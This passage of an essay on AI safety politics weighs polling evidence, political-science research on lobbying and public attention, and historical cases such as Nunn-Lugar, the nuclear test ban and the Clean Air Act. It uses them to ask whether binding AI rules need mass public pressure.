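Some respondents agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, perhaps from politeness or because they want to finish quickly. Suppose 50% of people want the government to license advanced AI, 30% don't, and the other 20% have no opinion and agree with whatever they hear. Then 70% will agree with "the government should license advanced AI", but 50% of a similar group will agree with "the government should not license advanced AI". The two results add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the agreement bias. A pollster who asks only the first question will report a large majority for licensing when only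 half of people want it.

Offering two opposing answers removes this bias but can hide indifference. When NBC asked in March 2026 which party was better at handling AI, 20% chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Another 33% said neither was doing a good job and 24% said they were about the same. A month later, in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, voters favoured the Democrats by 51% to 46%, leaving only 3% without a preference. Most of the voters who had no preference in March can't have formed one in a few weeks, so they probably picked a side because the question left them little choice.

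The same thing happens when pollsters ask about AI itself. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, respondents split 50% to 49% over whether AI was good or bad for them personally. In April, Fox News had offered "no difference" as an answer, and 43% chose it, while 30% said AI hurt their personal lives and 26% said it helped.

Offering a "not sure" option may also lower the measured opposition to AI. Early in 2026, Blue Rose Research asked people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. It found that 39% were pessimistic, 18% were optimistic and 29% were not sure. Soon afterwards, NBC found that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The questions differ, so the "not sure" option may not explain the whole 18-point gap. Even so, the share of Americans with a settled negative opinion of AI could be closer to 40% than to 57%.

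Wording may also affect how people vote. Lundry found that the side favouring restrictions averaged 76% in local measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't. But those nine include the one restriction that failed, in Harwood, where only about a quarter of voters backed it. The other eight average about 69%, which shrinks the gap from 12 points to 7. The measures also proposed different things in different towns, so the wording may not explain the remaining gap.

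### From opinion to votes

The August survey offers some evidence that opinions about data centres affect votes. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opponents remained more likely to support Democrats after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But voters sometimes adopt their candidate's opinions, so their choice of candidate could have influenced their views on data centres instead. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centres, which left Democrats with less to gain from the issue.

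These polls have no comparable result for AI safety, because none asked how people would vote if two candidates disagreed over testing or licensing frontier models. An organised constituency is even harder to find in a survey. Trippenbach and colleagues identified two groups, called Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, as more likely than others to take civic action over AI. The researchers drew these categories from survey answers, and the people in them don't know they belong to a group. The more than 30,000 people who have written to legislators through ControlAI are better evidence of organisation, though they are few and live in two countries.

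Of the four kinds of support, AI safety clearly has agreement, at least for caution and for rules in general. Salience is growing from a low level, but much of it comes from concern about data centres and the cost of living. The polls don't show that many people will base their vote on AI safety, or that those who would are organised enough for politicians to fear them.

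## What political science finds about public attention and lobbying

Polls show what people want from AI policy, but not who gets their way when few voters are paying attention. Political scientists have studied that question in other areas, including company takeovers, hospital safety and mining. Their findings support part of Hanson's advice about pulling sideways and part of the case for public pressure.

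### Takeover rules and quiet politics

Culpepper developed the idea of quiet politics by studying hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys control of a company against its managers' wishes. Laws can make these takeovers easy or help managers block them. These laws can determine whether managers keep their jobs, but most voters have never thought about them.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan ended up with rules that were more permissive in some countries than in others. According to *Quiet politics*, a review of Culpepper's book, he concluded that the party in power did not explain the differences. In each country, the winning rules were the ones that managers of large companies preferred, often despite substantial political opposition. Culpepper (2010) sums up the finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

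Takeover law is complicated, and managers know more about it than legislators do. A legislator would have to study the subject for a long time to challenge their advice, and few voters would notice. Reporters have the same reason to take managers at their word. Governments therefore defer to managers' expertise, often by giving them seats on the committee that drafts the rules. If voters start to care, a rival party can gain by taking up the issue, and reporters have more reason to learn the details.

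In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members represented listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange, but not trade unions. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept what they most wanted, their defences against takeovers. A government that asks AI developers to draft their own code risks the same outcome.

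Business doesn't always win when the public is paying little attention. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, studied how Germany made producers responsible for single-use plastics. Officials limited the influence of business because they had their own expertise and their organisation had a strong interest in a different design. Simstich presents this single case as an exception to the usual pattern. It may help explain the chip rule of November 2026, since export-control officials had their own reasons to act. An agency that relies on developers for its knowledge of frontier models would be less able to limit their influence.

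*Frankenstein's bills*, a master's thesis (Kellogg, 2026), offers a broader test. It uses text analysis to compare sections of laws enacted in France, the United States and the European Union with the laws' titles. Higher lobbying spending was associated with sections less related to the title, except on highly salient issues. This fits Culpepper's account, but a section can stray from the title for innocent reasons, and the method can't show that a lobbyist put it there.

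Business is easier to defeat when an issue gets public attention, but it can still win. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes a Swiss campaign against high executive pay that followed the collapse of the airline Swissair in 2001. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters accepted it in 2013. Yet Swiss voters soundly rejected a higher inheritance tax after business leaders warned that it would drive investment away. German banks even drew public attention to European rules on bank capital, arguing that the rules would make it harder for small companies to borrow, and the campaign won them looser rules. AI companies can similarly warn of lost investment or of falling behind China.

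A subject that gets a lot of public attention can still have parts that get little. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government fought publicly over immigration and national culture while it kept bargaining quietly with foreign multinationals over investment. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, agrees that quiet politics has survived the rise of populism. Similarly, voters who are angry about a data centre near their homes may still leave the wording of an AI safety-testing law to the companies.

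### Presidents and party division

Frances Lee's research suggests that attention can make it harder for parties to agree. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), she analysed Senate voting from 1981 to 2004 and found the parties further apart on issues that the president championed, even after she controlled for the content of the issues. She argues that the other party gains little from a president's success and may lose by it, an explanation that Bazelon and Yglesias later drew on.

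The effect is clear on issues where the parties had no settled ideological positions. Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010), which relays Ezra Klein's account of Lee's work, reports that 39% of these issues ended in party-line votes in the Senate, but the share rose to 56% when the president took a position. Part of this gap may exist because presidents are more likely to take a position when they expect a fight.

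A later study, *Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support* (Baker 2016), used more than 6,000 votes in Congress from 1971 to 2010 to compare legislators from the two parties who otherwise had identical voting records. Members of the opposition party were about 6 percent less likely to support the president's priorities than members of his own party. The gap widened when the president gave an issue more time in his State of the Union speech, but only when the other party controlled the House or the Senate. Democrats will control at least one chamber from January 2027. If the pattern still holds, President Trump could lose Democratic votes for an AI bill by promoting it.

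Congress has become more partisan since these studies. In 2025, a majority of Republicans opposed a majority of Democrats in 85.3% of recorded votes, up from the previous record of 74.6% (Roll Call, *Vote Studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On votes where Trump took a position that year, 96% of Senate Republicans and 95% of House Republicans supported him (Roll Call, *Vote Studies 2025*, 2026). A safety bill that he opposes would therefore probably get few Republican votes.

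But recorded votes exaggerate the division, because Congress often passes uncontroversial bills without a recorded vote. The University of Maryland's *Majority Party Rules* reports that Lee and James Curry examined the votes that produced new laws from 1985 to 2016 and found lawmaking as bipartisan as ever. This is consistent with the Secret Congress hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a lack of publicity caused the cooperation.

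Lee's finding is compatible with Culpepper's. She studied attention from presidents and he studied attention from voters, but the two often rise together. When both are low, parties can agree more easily and organised business can more easily get the policies it wants. Whether advocates should want publicity therefore depends on who opposes them.

Suppose a bill needs the two parties to cooperate and must also survive any lobbying against it. If hardly anyone has heard of the bill, the parties have an 80% chance of cooperating, and the bill has a 20% chance of surviving a determined industry's lobbying. If the bill is famous, each chance is 50%. This example uses invented numbers and treats the two chances as independent.

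| | Unknown bill | Famous bill |
|---|---|---|
| No industry opposes it | 80% | 50% |
| A determined industry opposes it | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |

Public attention helps the bill that lobbyists oppose because it makes the bill 2.5 times as likely to survive their lobbying, which more than makes up for the loss of cooperation. The unopposed bill gets no such benefit, so attention only makes cooperation less likely.

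### How often lobbying changes policy

Case studies can't show how often business wins in general, so Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of the issues lobbyists in Washington were working on. They chose organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the fees paid to social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

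Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and it still had not changed on 58 after four years. Of the other 40, 27 had changed significantly and 13 modestly. Lobbying on most issues had started before the study and continued after it. It is therefore normal for an AI bill to fail in one Congress, and its supporters should plan for several attempts.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of 64 issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. For individual organisations, the correlation between success and each measure of resources was below 0.10, so each measure explained less than 1% of the variation in success.

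Rich groups were often on the same side as poor ones, which helps to explain this result. For example, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on phone bills recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans. Wealthy groups also attracted wealthy opponents. And existing laws reflected what powerful groups had won earlier, so a company could be content even if lobbying brought it nothing new. This last explanation makes the study less reassuring than it seems, because frontier developers mostly benefit from the lack of binding rules and only have to prevent change to keep that benefit.

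Money may matter more when one side has far more of it, which happened on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy with a large advantage won on six of seven issues, while challengers with a large advantage won on five of 12. Business also beat labour unions on nine of the 11 issues where they were on opposite sides, but won nine of 16 against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. A licensing bill that set the AI industry against a few nonprofits could be similarly unequal, unless other industries joined the nonprofits.

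The president's administration made a larger difference than money did. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated the administration's effect with a statistical model that held other factors at typical values.

| Two-year outcome | Without the administration's involvement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy survives when the administration pushes for change | 88% | 29% |
| Challengers win some change when the administration defends existing policy | 24% | 6% |

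These estimates rest on only 12 issues on which the administration pushed for change and 18 on which it defended existing policy. They also describe the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations, which may have chosen fights they expected to win. Still, they suggest that Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle to binding AI rules than the industry's spending. Defenders of state laws such as California's SB 53 have an advantage in Congress because those laws are now the existing policy, but they could lose much of it if the White House pushes for federal preemption.

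The study is a weak test of whether attention helps change policy. It measured attention from the press and government, which may differ from how much voters care.

| Attention to the issue | Issues | Policy changed within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| High | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| Very high | 7 | 4 (57%) |

Policy changed more often on prominent issues, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reporters may also cover an issue because a policy change is already likely. The table counts changes of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the public or organised business got what it wanted.

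Two features of the sample limit what we can learn from it about AI. First, it probably undercounts issues that agencies or courts settle without Congress, as they do with many narrow AI measures. Second, most of its issues were old, so Baumgartner and colleagues could not study how a new issue is first framed. Participants reframed only four of the 98 issues, which is discouraging for advocates who hope to present AI safety as "AI Lawfulness", but AI may still be new enough for advocates to influence its first framing.

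### Whose preferences policy follows

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared federal policy with the preferences of average and affluent Americans and the positions of major interest groups. Once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

Critics object mainly that average and affluent Americans usually want the same thing. Suppose the two groups agree on 90 of 100 proposals and the government always does what the affluent want. Average citizens then get their way on those 90, even though their opinions have no effect. Only the proposals on which the groups differ provide evidence about who has influence, so small errors in measuring their opinions can greatly affect the study's results.

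If rich and average Americans both favour AI safety rules, the comparison of their influence matters less for AI than the result for interest groups. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles that result with the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues. It argues that the positions of a small top tier of groups influence which policies pass, even though the two sides' total resources cancel out. If so, the number of organisations that endorse an AI bill would matter less than whether a few established ones oppose it.

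Gilens and Page could study only proposals that pollsters had asked about, and pollsters rarely ask about details such as reporting deadlines or which AI models a law covers. Kellogg adds that studies which treat each policy as a single win or loss can miss influence over a bill's details. A law might contain the main rule voters wanted along with exemptions an industry wanted, and a researcher would count it as a victory for public opinion.

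Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that policies in American states often went against majority opinion but followed it more closely on issues that received more attention. Their study supports the case for public pressure more directly than Gilens and Page's does, because it compares issues that received more attention with issues that received less.

This evidence came from subjects such as abortion and immigration, on which many people already held firm views. Few voters have a firm view on how a developer should assess catastrophic risk, so legislators may have no clear majority to follow. Subjects that get more public attention may also be simpler, which would make it easier for voters to notice when a legislator ignores them. Publicity for a technical AI bill might therefore have less effect than publicity for an abortion bill, unless advocates can reduce the choice to something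 voters recognise, such as whether an outside tester must approve a model before release.

### Salience and business opposition together

Public attention therefore seems to matter most when organised business opposes a measure. The table sorts four cases by level of public attention and whether organised business was opposed. Three of the cases come from Baumgartner and colleagues, who did not group them this way. The classification of the two cases in the first row as low-attention is a judgement rather than a measurement.

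| | Little organised business opposition | Strong organised business opposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Low salience** | US law on needle-stick injuries in hospitals: passed both chambers without a vote against it | US limit on waste and processing sites at mines: officials adopted it, and the next administration rescinded it |
| **High salience** | No Child Left Behind, a US education law: passed as a major presidential initiative | Swiss proposal on executive pay: 67.9% of voters accepted it |

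The needle-stick law told the federal workplace safety agency to write rules that would reduce injuries to hospital staff. Nobody tried to repeal it. A similarly narrow AI measure, such as funding for technical standards, has a good chance without public support. The main risk to it is neglect, and a mass campaign would add little.

The mining rule began in 1997, when the Interior Department's chief lawyer decided that an 1872 law allowed only one mill site, a plot for processing ore and supporting the mine, for each mining claim. Mining companies asked Congress to overturn the decision. They won in the Senate but not in the House, and by the end of 1999 they had secured an exemption for just one proposed mine. After George W. Bush became president, his appointees withdrew the policy. Officials can impose a narrow AI measure on an unwilling industry in the same way, but it is likely to last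 only while the administration supports it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was also dropped after the presidency changed hands.

No Child Left Behind drew a great deal of attention and had the president's involvement, yet it passed, so such involvement doesn't always produce deadlock. A prominent AI measure that companies accept, perhaps one to protect children from chatbots, could also pass. Publicity would help advocates less on such a measure than in a fight with industry, and it would risk making the measure look like one party's cause.

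The executive-pay vote is the most encouraging example for supporters of a public campaign, but it took place under rules that let citizens put a proposal to a national vote. American voters have no such power over federal law, so a campaign for licensing frontier models would have to work through members of Congress and probably overcome a president's veto. The defeat of the Swiss inheritance tax also shows that business can win a public fight. The prediction is therefore only that a costly AI measure is less likely to pass without public pressure.

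A measure can also move from one cell to another. A disclosure bill may look harmless to companies until their trade group reads the draft and finds that it would expose commercial secrets. The bill's supporters can then remove the disputed clause, or try to make voters care about the bill before the companies persuade legislators to drop it.

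## Earlier cases from nuclear arms, asteroids and air pollution

People who think AI safety policy can do without popular support usually cite asteroids and loose nuclear weapons as cases where officials acted without public demand, while those who think it needs support usually cite nuclear fallout and air pollution as cases where public pressure worked. Five questions make the cases easier to compare: what did supporters want, who would lose from it, who had the authority to grant it, how much did the public care, and did the result last?

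### The search for dangerous asteroids

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* counts asteroid impacts among the risks that officials handle best without popular demand. That is fair for the largest asteroids, but less so for smaller ones that could still destroy a city.

An asteroid 1 kilometre across could cause a global catastrophe. About 200 near-Earth asteroids above that size, roughly a fifth of the total, were known in 1998, when Congress told NASA to search for the rest, according to *Astronomy* (2025). NASA was supposed to find 90% of them by 2008 and was close to that target by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010).

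In 2005 Congress added a harder target, to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA missed it. In February 2026 its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that NASA had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 such asteroids near Earth (The Washington Times, 2026).

NASA hopes to find most of these with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, says the telescope will take 10 to 12 years to meet the target. A lack of funds had already forced NASA to delay the launch from 2026 to 2028, which raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. On that schedule, NASA will meet the target between 2038 and 2040, almost 20 years late.

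No industry loses money when astronomers find an asteroid, so nobody lobbied against the search. But the telescope competes with other NASA projects for funds, and no politician expects to lose votes by delaying it. Publicly funded AI testing could have the same problem. Congress might approve it without opposition and then underfund it for years.

Publicity also played a part in the asteroid programme. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks visible through small telescopes. That month a House committee asked NASA to plan a search for large asteroids and comets. In 2013 a 20-metre asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. McMillan et al. (2026), who run a NASA-funded survey, write that after that impact they began to prioritise smaller objects as well. In both cases, the news gave officials a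 reason to do more, although nobody had organised a campaign.

### Nunn-Lugar and Soviet nuclear weapons

In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democrats who chaired the Senate and House armed services committees, proposed letting the president spend up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in November. The American economy was weak, and a Democrat had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania by campaigning on problems at home. Members of Congress didn't want voters to see them sending money to Moscow.

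Nunn tried again within days, this time with the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Both belonged to a group of experts and politicians, funded by the Carnegie Corporation, that met to discuss how to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Some of its members had contributed to a report on where the Soviet weapons were. According to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, a forum post, Nunn and Lugar invited a group of senators to breakfast on 21 November to hear from Ash Carter, who had co-written the report.

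The Senate soon approved the new proposal by 86 votes to 8. NTI (2012), a nuclear security organisation that Nunn co-founded, says that senators who disliked the politics were "won over on the substance". The proposal had also changed, and now allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million from existing defence funds on securing and destroying weapons, and a further $100 million on transporting emergency supplies. Supporters could now defend most of the money as spending on American security, which was easier than defending foreign aid.

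This is a good example of the inside strategy. A few respected senators and a well-prepared expert changed the result in a couple of weeks, even though public opinion was against them. But no American industry stood to lose, and the collapse of a nuclear power was an unusually persuasive reason to act. If an expert briefs senators on a licensing regime for AI, the senators will also have been briefed by AI developers.

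The programme paid for equipment and contractors to dismantle missiles, submarines and bombers and to secure nuclear material. Over about two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. The National Security Archive's *About Nunn-Lugar Project* calls this "proliferation in reverse" and treats the programme as key to it.

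Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because arms treaties already required deep cuts. The Cato Institute argued in the 1990s that the programme had done relatively little and turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy. That judgement was premature, because much of the dismantling came later, but the slow start shows that a large vote in Congress doesn't guarantee quick results.

Russia, rather than American voters, ended the programme's work there. In 2012 the Russian government said it would not renew the agreement, a narrower one replaced it in 2013, and most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security stopped at the end of 2014. The missiles already destroyed were gone for good, but few AI measures would have such a permanent effect, since a developer can drop a safety test as soon as the rule requiring it ends.

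### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air. The explosions produced strontium-90, a radioactive substance that fell on pastures and got into cows' milk. The body stores strontium-90 in bones and teeth, as it does calcium.

In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Teeth retain strontium absorbed while they form, so comparing teeth from children born in different years showed whether exposure was rising. The group collected about 300,000 teeth. Its first results, published in 1961, gave parents an understandable measure of an invisible danger by showing that strontium levels had risen during the 1950s.

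The New York Review of Books describes the 1963 test ban treaty as the culmination of a worldwide campaign against nuclear tests. It argues that contaminated milk was a more effective issue for opponents of the arms race than the general danger of nuclear war. AI campaigners make a similar choice when they talk about children or jobs instead of extinction.

Polls give a less consistent picture of public demand. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers collected Gallup's questions from the period, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes another Gallup result. Harris (1963) polled Americans just before the final talks, in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*.

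| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1957 | Should the US agree to stop testing if all other countries do? | 64% yes, 28% no |
| April 1958 | Should the US stop testing? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| July 1961 | Approval of nuclear testing | Two to one in favour |
| July 1963 | Support for a test-ban agreement | 73%, described as cautious |
| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the treaty? | 61% yes, 18% no, 21% no opinion |

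Much of the change between 1957 and 1958 probably comes from the wording, because the second question didn't say that other countries would stop too. The Soviet Union also launched the first satellite, Sputnik, between the two polls. Americans were willing to give up testing if their rivals did, but didn't demand that their own government stop first.

Many people had no opinion on the test ban treaty even when it was finished. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which only about 13% of men and women opposed the treaty, but 21.5% of men and 47.3% of women had no opinion or hadn't heard of it. Women had led some of the best-known protests against testing, so a movement can be active even when much of the group it comes from isn't following the issue.

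The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the main rival explanation for the treaty. Fear of fallout had been widespread for years, but talks begun in 1958 had not produced an agreement. The crisis gave both leaders a stronger reason to show that they could reach one. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation* argues that Kennedy's work on disarmament over the following year was partly an attempt to calm public fears of nuclear war. On that account, public opinion still mattered, but people feared nuclear war as well as fallout.

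Officials also had their own reasons. The National Security Archive lists these concerns behind the American position: world opinion, pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme, and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The negotiators also made agreement easier by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect without inspections that the Soviet Union resisted.

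Public support probably mattered most in the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for ratification of the 1963 test ban treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covered underground tests. *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle* (Moore, 1999) reports that, a week after the vote, Gallup found that most Americans supported such a treaty in principle but few knew about the vote. Senators had little to fear from voters who didn't know what they had done. But the two treaties also differed in what they banned, and the later one came before a more hostile Senate.

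The 1963 treaty, which is still in force, greatly reduced fallout but didn't slow the arms race. EBSCO's reference article notes that underground testing increased afterwards, and the New York Review essay calls the treaty "a bonanza for the military". The weapons laboratories therefore lost much less than the campaign's success suggests. Once the milk was safer, many people stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons, a decline in concern that the historian Boyer (1984) traces in *From Activism to Apathy*.

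Public pressure helped remove the harm people could see but left much of the larger danger in place. Anton Leicht fears the same outcome for AI. People who care mainly about catastrophic risk can't assume that a campaign about chatbots and children will continue once chatbots are safer for children.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is better evidence that public pressure matters, because it imposed large costs on powerful companies. It required the federal government to set national limits on air pollution, and car makers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years. The car makers said they didn't have the technology to do this.

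On 22 April 1970, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day's rallies, lectures and clean-ups, according to its organisers. *The Past and Future Politics of U.S. Environmental Reforms* (Loewentheil, 2013) places the clean air and water laws of the early 1970s among several reforms that followed widespread grassroots mobilisation and strong public support.

Competition between politicians helped turn this concern into a strict law. President Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed national air standards in February 1970. Edmund Muskie, the Democratic senator in charge of pollution bills, was likely to be his opponent at the next presidential election and had a reputation on the environment to protect. In May, a group led by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused Muskie in a report of being too soft on industry. Muskie responded with a much tougher bill, which the Senate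 passed by 73 votes to none. Nixon signed the final law on December 31.

Culpepper describes this process, in which a rival party can gain by taking up an issue once voters care about it. Each man had a reason to propose a stricter law than the other, and neither wanted to defend the car industry. The process depends on both parties wanting credit for the same thing. In 2026 President Trump opposed binding AI rules, so Democrats who proposed a strict law were not competing with him to write a stricter one.

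The car makers won several extensions, and new cars met the main targets only in the early 1980s. But the law stayed in force, and Congress strengthened it in 1990. Environmental groups had become large professional organisations by the time President Reagan and his allies tried to weaken environmental rules in the 1980s. The groups recruited hundreds of thousands of new supporters by post while lobbying Congress, according to the political scientist Skocpol (2013) in *Naming the Problem*. The excitement of Earth Day had faded long before, but organised supporters remained to defend the rules it had helped to win.

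### Acid rain and the limits on sulphur

The 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act included a new way to reduce acid rain, which comes mainly from the sulphur dioxide that coal-fired power stations release. Congress capped total emissions and gave power companies allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A company that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that would have to pay more for the same cut.

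*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how well this worked. The first phase began in 1995 with 263 of the dirtiest generating units, and the second extended the cap to about 3,200. Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004 and 5.1 million by 2010. Trading cost at least 15% less than conventional rules would have. About a third of the early reduction was due to luck, because cheaper rail freight made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana affordable further east.

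Power companies and high-sulphur coal mines had the most to lose. Congress made the law easier for them to accept by giving the allowances away, which let it direct these valuable permits to places that would otherwise have objected. Congress also encouraged some power stations to install filters so they could keep burning high-sulphur coal.

Insiders designed the trading plan. Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, worked on it with an electricity executive and President George H. W. Bush's White House. But acid rain had been a public concern for years, which helped put it on the agenda, and Bush had promised in his 1988 campaign to act on it. Schmalensee and Stavins say the size of the emissions cut reflected a wish to satisfy environmental groups and to be seen keeping that promise.

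The emissions cuts outlasted the trading system. The law gave regulators no power to tighten the cap when research showed that sulphur pollution was killing people. President George W. Bush's administration tried to tighten it through a new rule, but a court struck the rule down in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The rule's replacement restricted trading between states, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents. Emissions stayed low because other rules limited them. An AI law that fixes a threshold and gives nobody the authority to change it could have similar problems.

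### The carbon cap that failed

After the success of 1990, environmental groups hoped to do the same for carbon dioxide. In 2007 several of the largest, including Krupp's, joined the heads of more than two dozen companies in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They spent two years negotiating a detailed plan for a national carbon cap with tradable allowances. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill along these lines, usually called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors. The Senate gave up in July 2010 without a final vote.

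Skocpol blames a strategy that relied on bargaining between insiders. The environmental groups expected companies to bring Republican votes with them, but the companies could support the plan inside USCAP while their trade associations lobbied against it. The groups couldn't do the same without breaking up the partnership, so they kept making concessions.

The campaign made some effort to reach the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year, and a second group spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. But the advertisements were vague, about green jobs and energy independence, and nobody expected ordinary citizens to follow the bill. In May 2009 only 24% of people told a pollster they understood the term "cap and trade". Opponents had a simpler message, that cap and trade was a tax that would cost each family up to $3,100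 a year. Grist's *Lessons from Senate climate fail* (2010), written by a campaign participant, recalls that supporters were still celebrating the House vote when their opponents launched a counter-attack over the summer.

Skocpol compares this with the campaign for President Obama's health reform, which passed the same Congress in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now (HCAN) had a budget of $47 million over two years, much less than the climate groups had for advertising. It used the money to connect unions and community groups across the country, so that members of Congress heard from organised constituents.

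HCAN wanted a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. HCAN gave up the government plan, its main demand, but kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. That April, an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster made a climate deal harder because the negotiators had planned concessions to oil states. It might have helped a campaign for a different climate bill, but no group like HCAN existed to run one.

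Her comparison distinguishes advertising from an organised constituency, which matters for AI groups that buy large audiences online. But her evidence that HCAN made the difference is mostly the timing and its activity in the districts. The Washington insiders she interviewed didn't give it much credit.

#### Recession, Senate rules and party division

The recession is a simpler explanation. Loewentheil writes that it made people more worried about energy prices, which made them easier for opponents to frighten. Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator, attacked the proposal as "a national energy tax in the middle of a recession", according to National Geographic (2010). Skocpol replies that health reform passed during the same recession. But health reform offered families insurance, whereas a carbon cap would have raised the price of energy, so the recession may have hurt the cap's chances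 more.

Senate rules were a bigger obstacle. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* says the climate bill failed mainly for structural reasons, above all the need for 60 votes. In the House, 83% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans supported the bill. If the Senate had split the same way in late 2009, when it had 60 members in the Democratic caucus and 40 Republicans, the bill would have received about 51 votes, a majority but about nine short of 60.

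Health reform had an easier path than climate legislation. All 60 members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for it in December 2009, before Brown's victory, and Congress then completed it through a procedure that needed only a simple majority. In These Times' *Giant Green Steps* argues that a more energetic climate movement probably could not have overcome the filibuster. HCAN worked to keep Democrats united, but climate campaigners also had to win over Republicans or Democrats from coal and oil states.

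Party division made that very difficult. In 1990, 87% of Republicans in each chamber voted for the Clean Air Act changes. By 2009, Republicans who backed a carbon cap risked losing a primary, and even John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, dropped his support. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* traces the failure to the radicalisation of the conservative movement. Skocpol largely agrees, arguing that opponents didn't need to persuade most of the public as long as they had influence within the Republican Party. This weakens the case for a general public campaign, because national support wouldn't have moved the senators whose votes were missing. A campaign would also have needed organised supporters among Republicans.

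Lobbying had a measurable effect on the bill, but perhaps not a decisive one, because many other things also had to go wrong for it to fail. In *Learning from past climate policy failures*, the economist Kyle Meng summarises research he did with Ashwin Rode on the companies that expected to gain or lose from the bill. Meng and Rode estimate that lobbying by publicly listed companies reduced its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Companies spent more than $700 million on lobbying over the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

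These explanations overlap. Loewentheil suggests that Obama prioritised health reform partly because he thought it had more public support, so weak mobilisation could have deprived the climate bill of his attention as well as votes. Skocpol argues that stronger leadership from Obama could not have saved the bill, because the missing votes were Republican. Most plausibly, an organised public was necessary to pass a carbon cap in 2010 but would probably not have been enough.

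### How far chosen cases can support a rule

| Case | Who would lose | Who had the authority | How much the public cared | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys, from 1998 | Other NASA projects, slightly | Congress and NASA | Briefly, after impacts in the news | Yes, but the second target is almost 20 years late |
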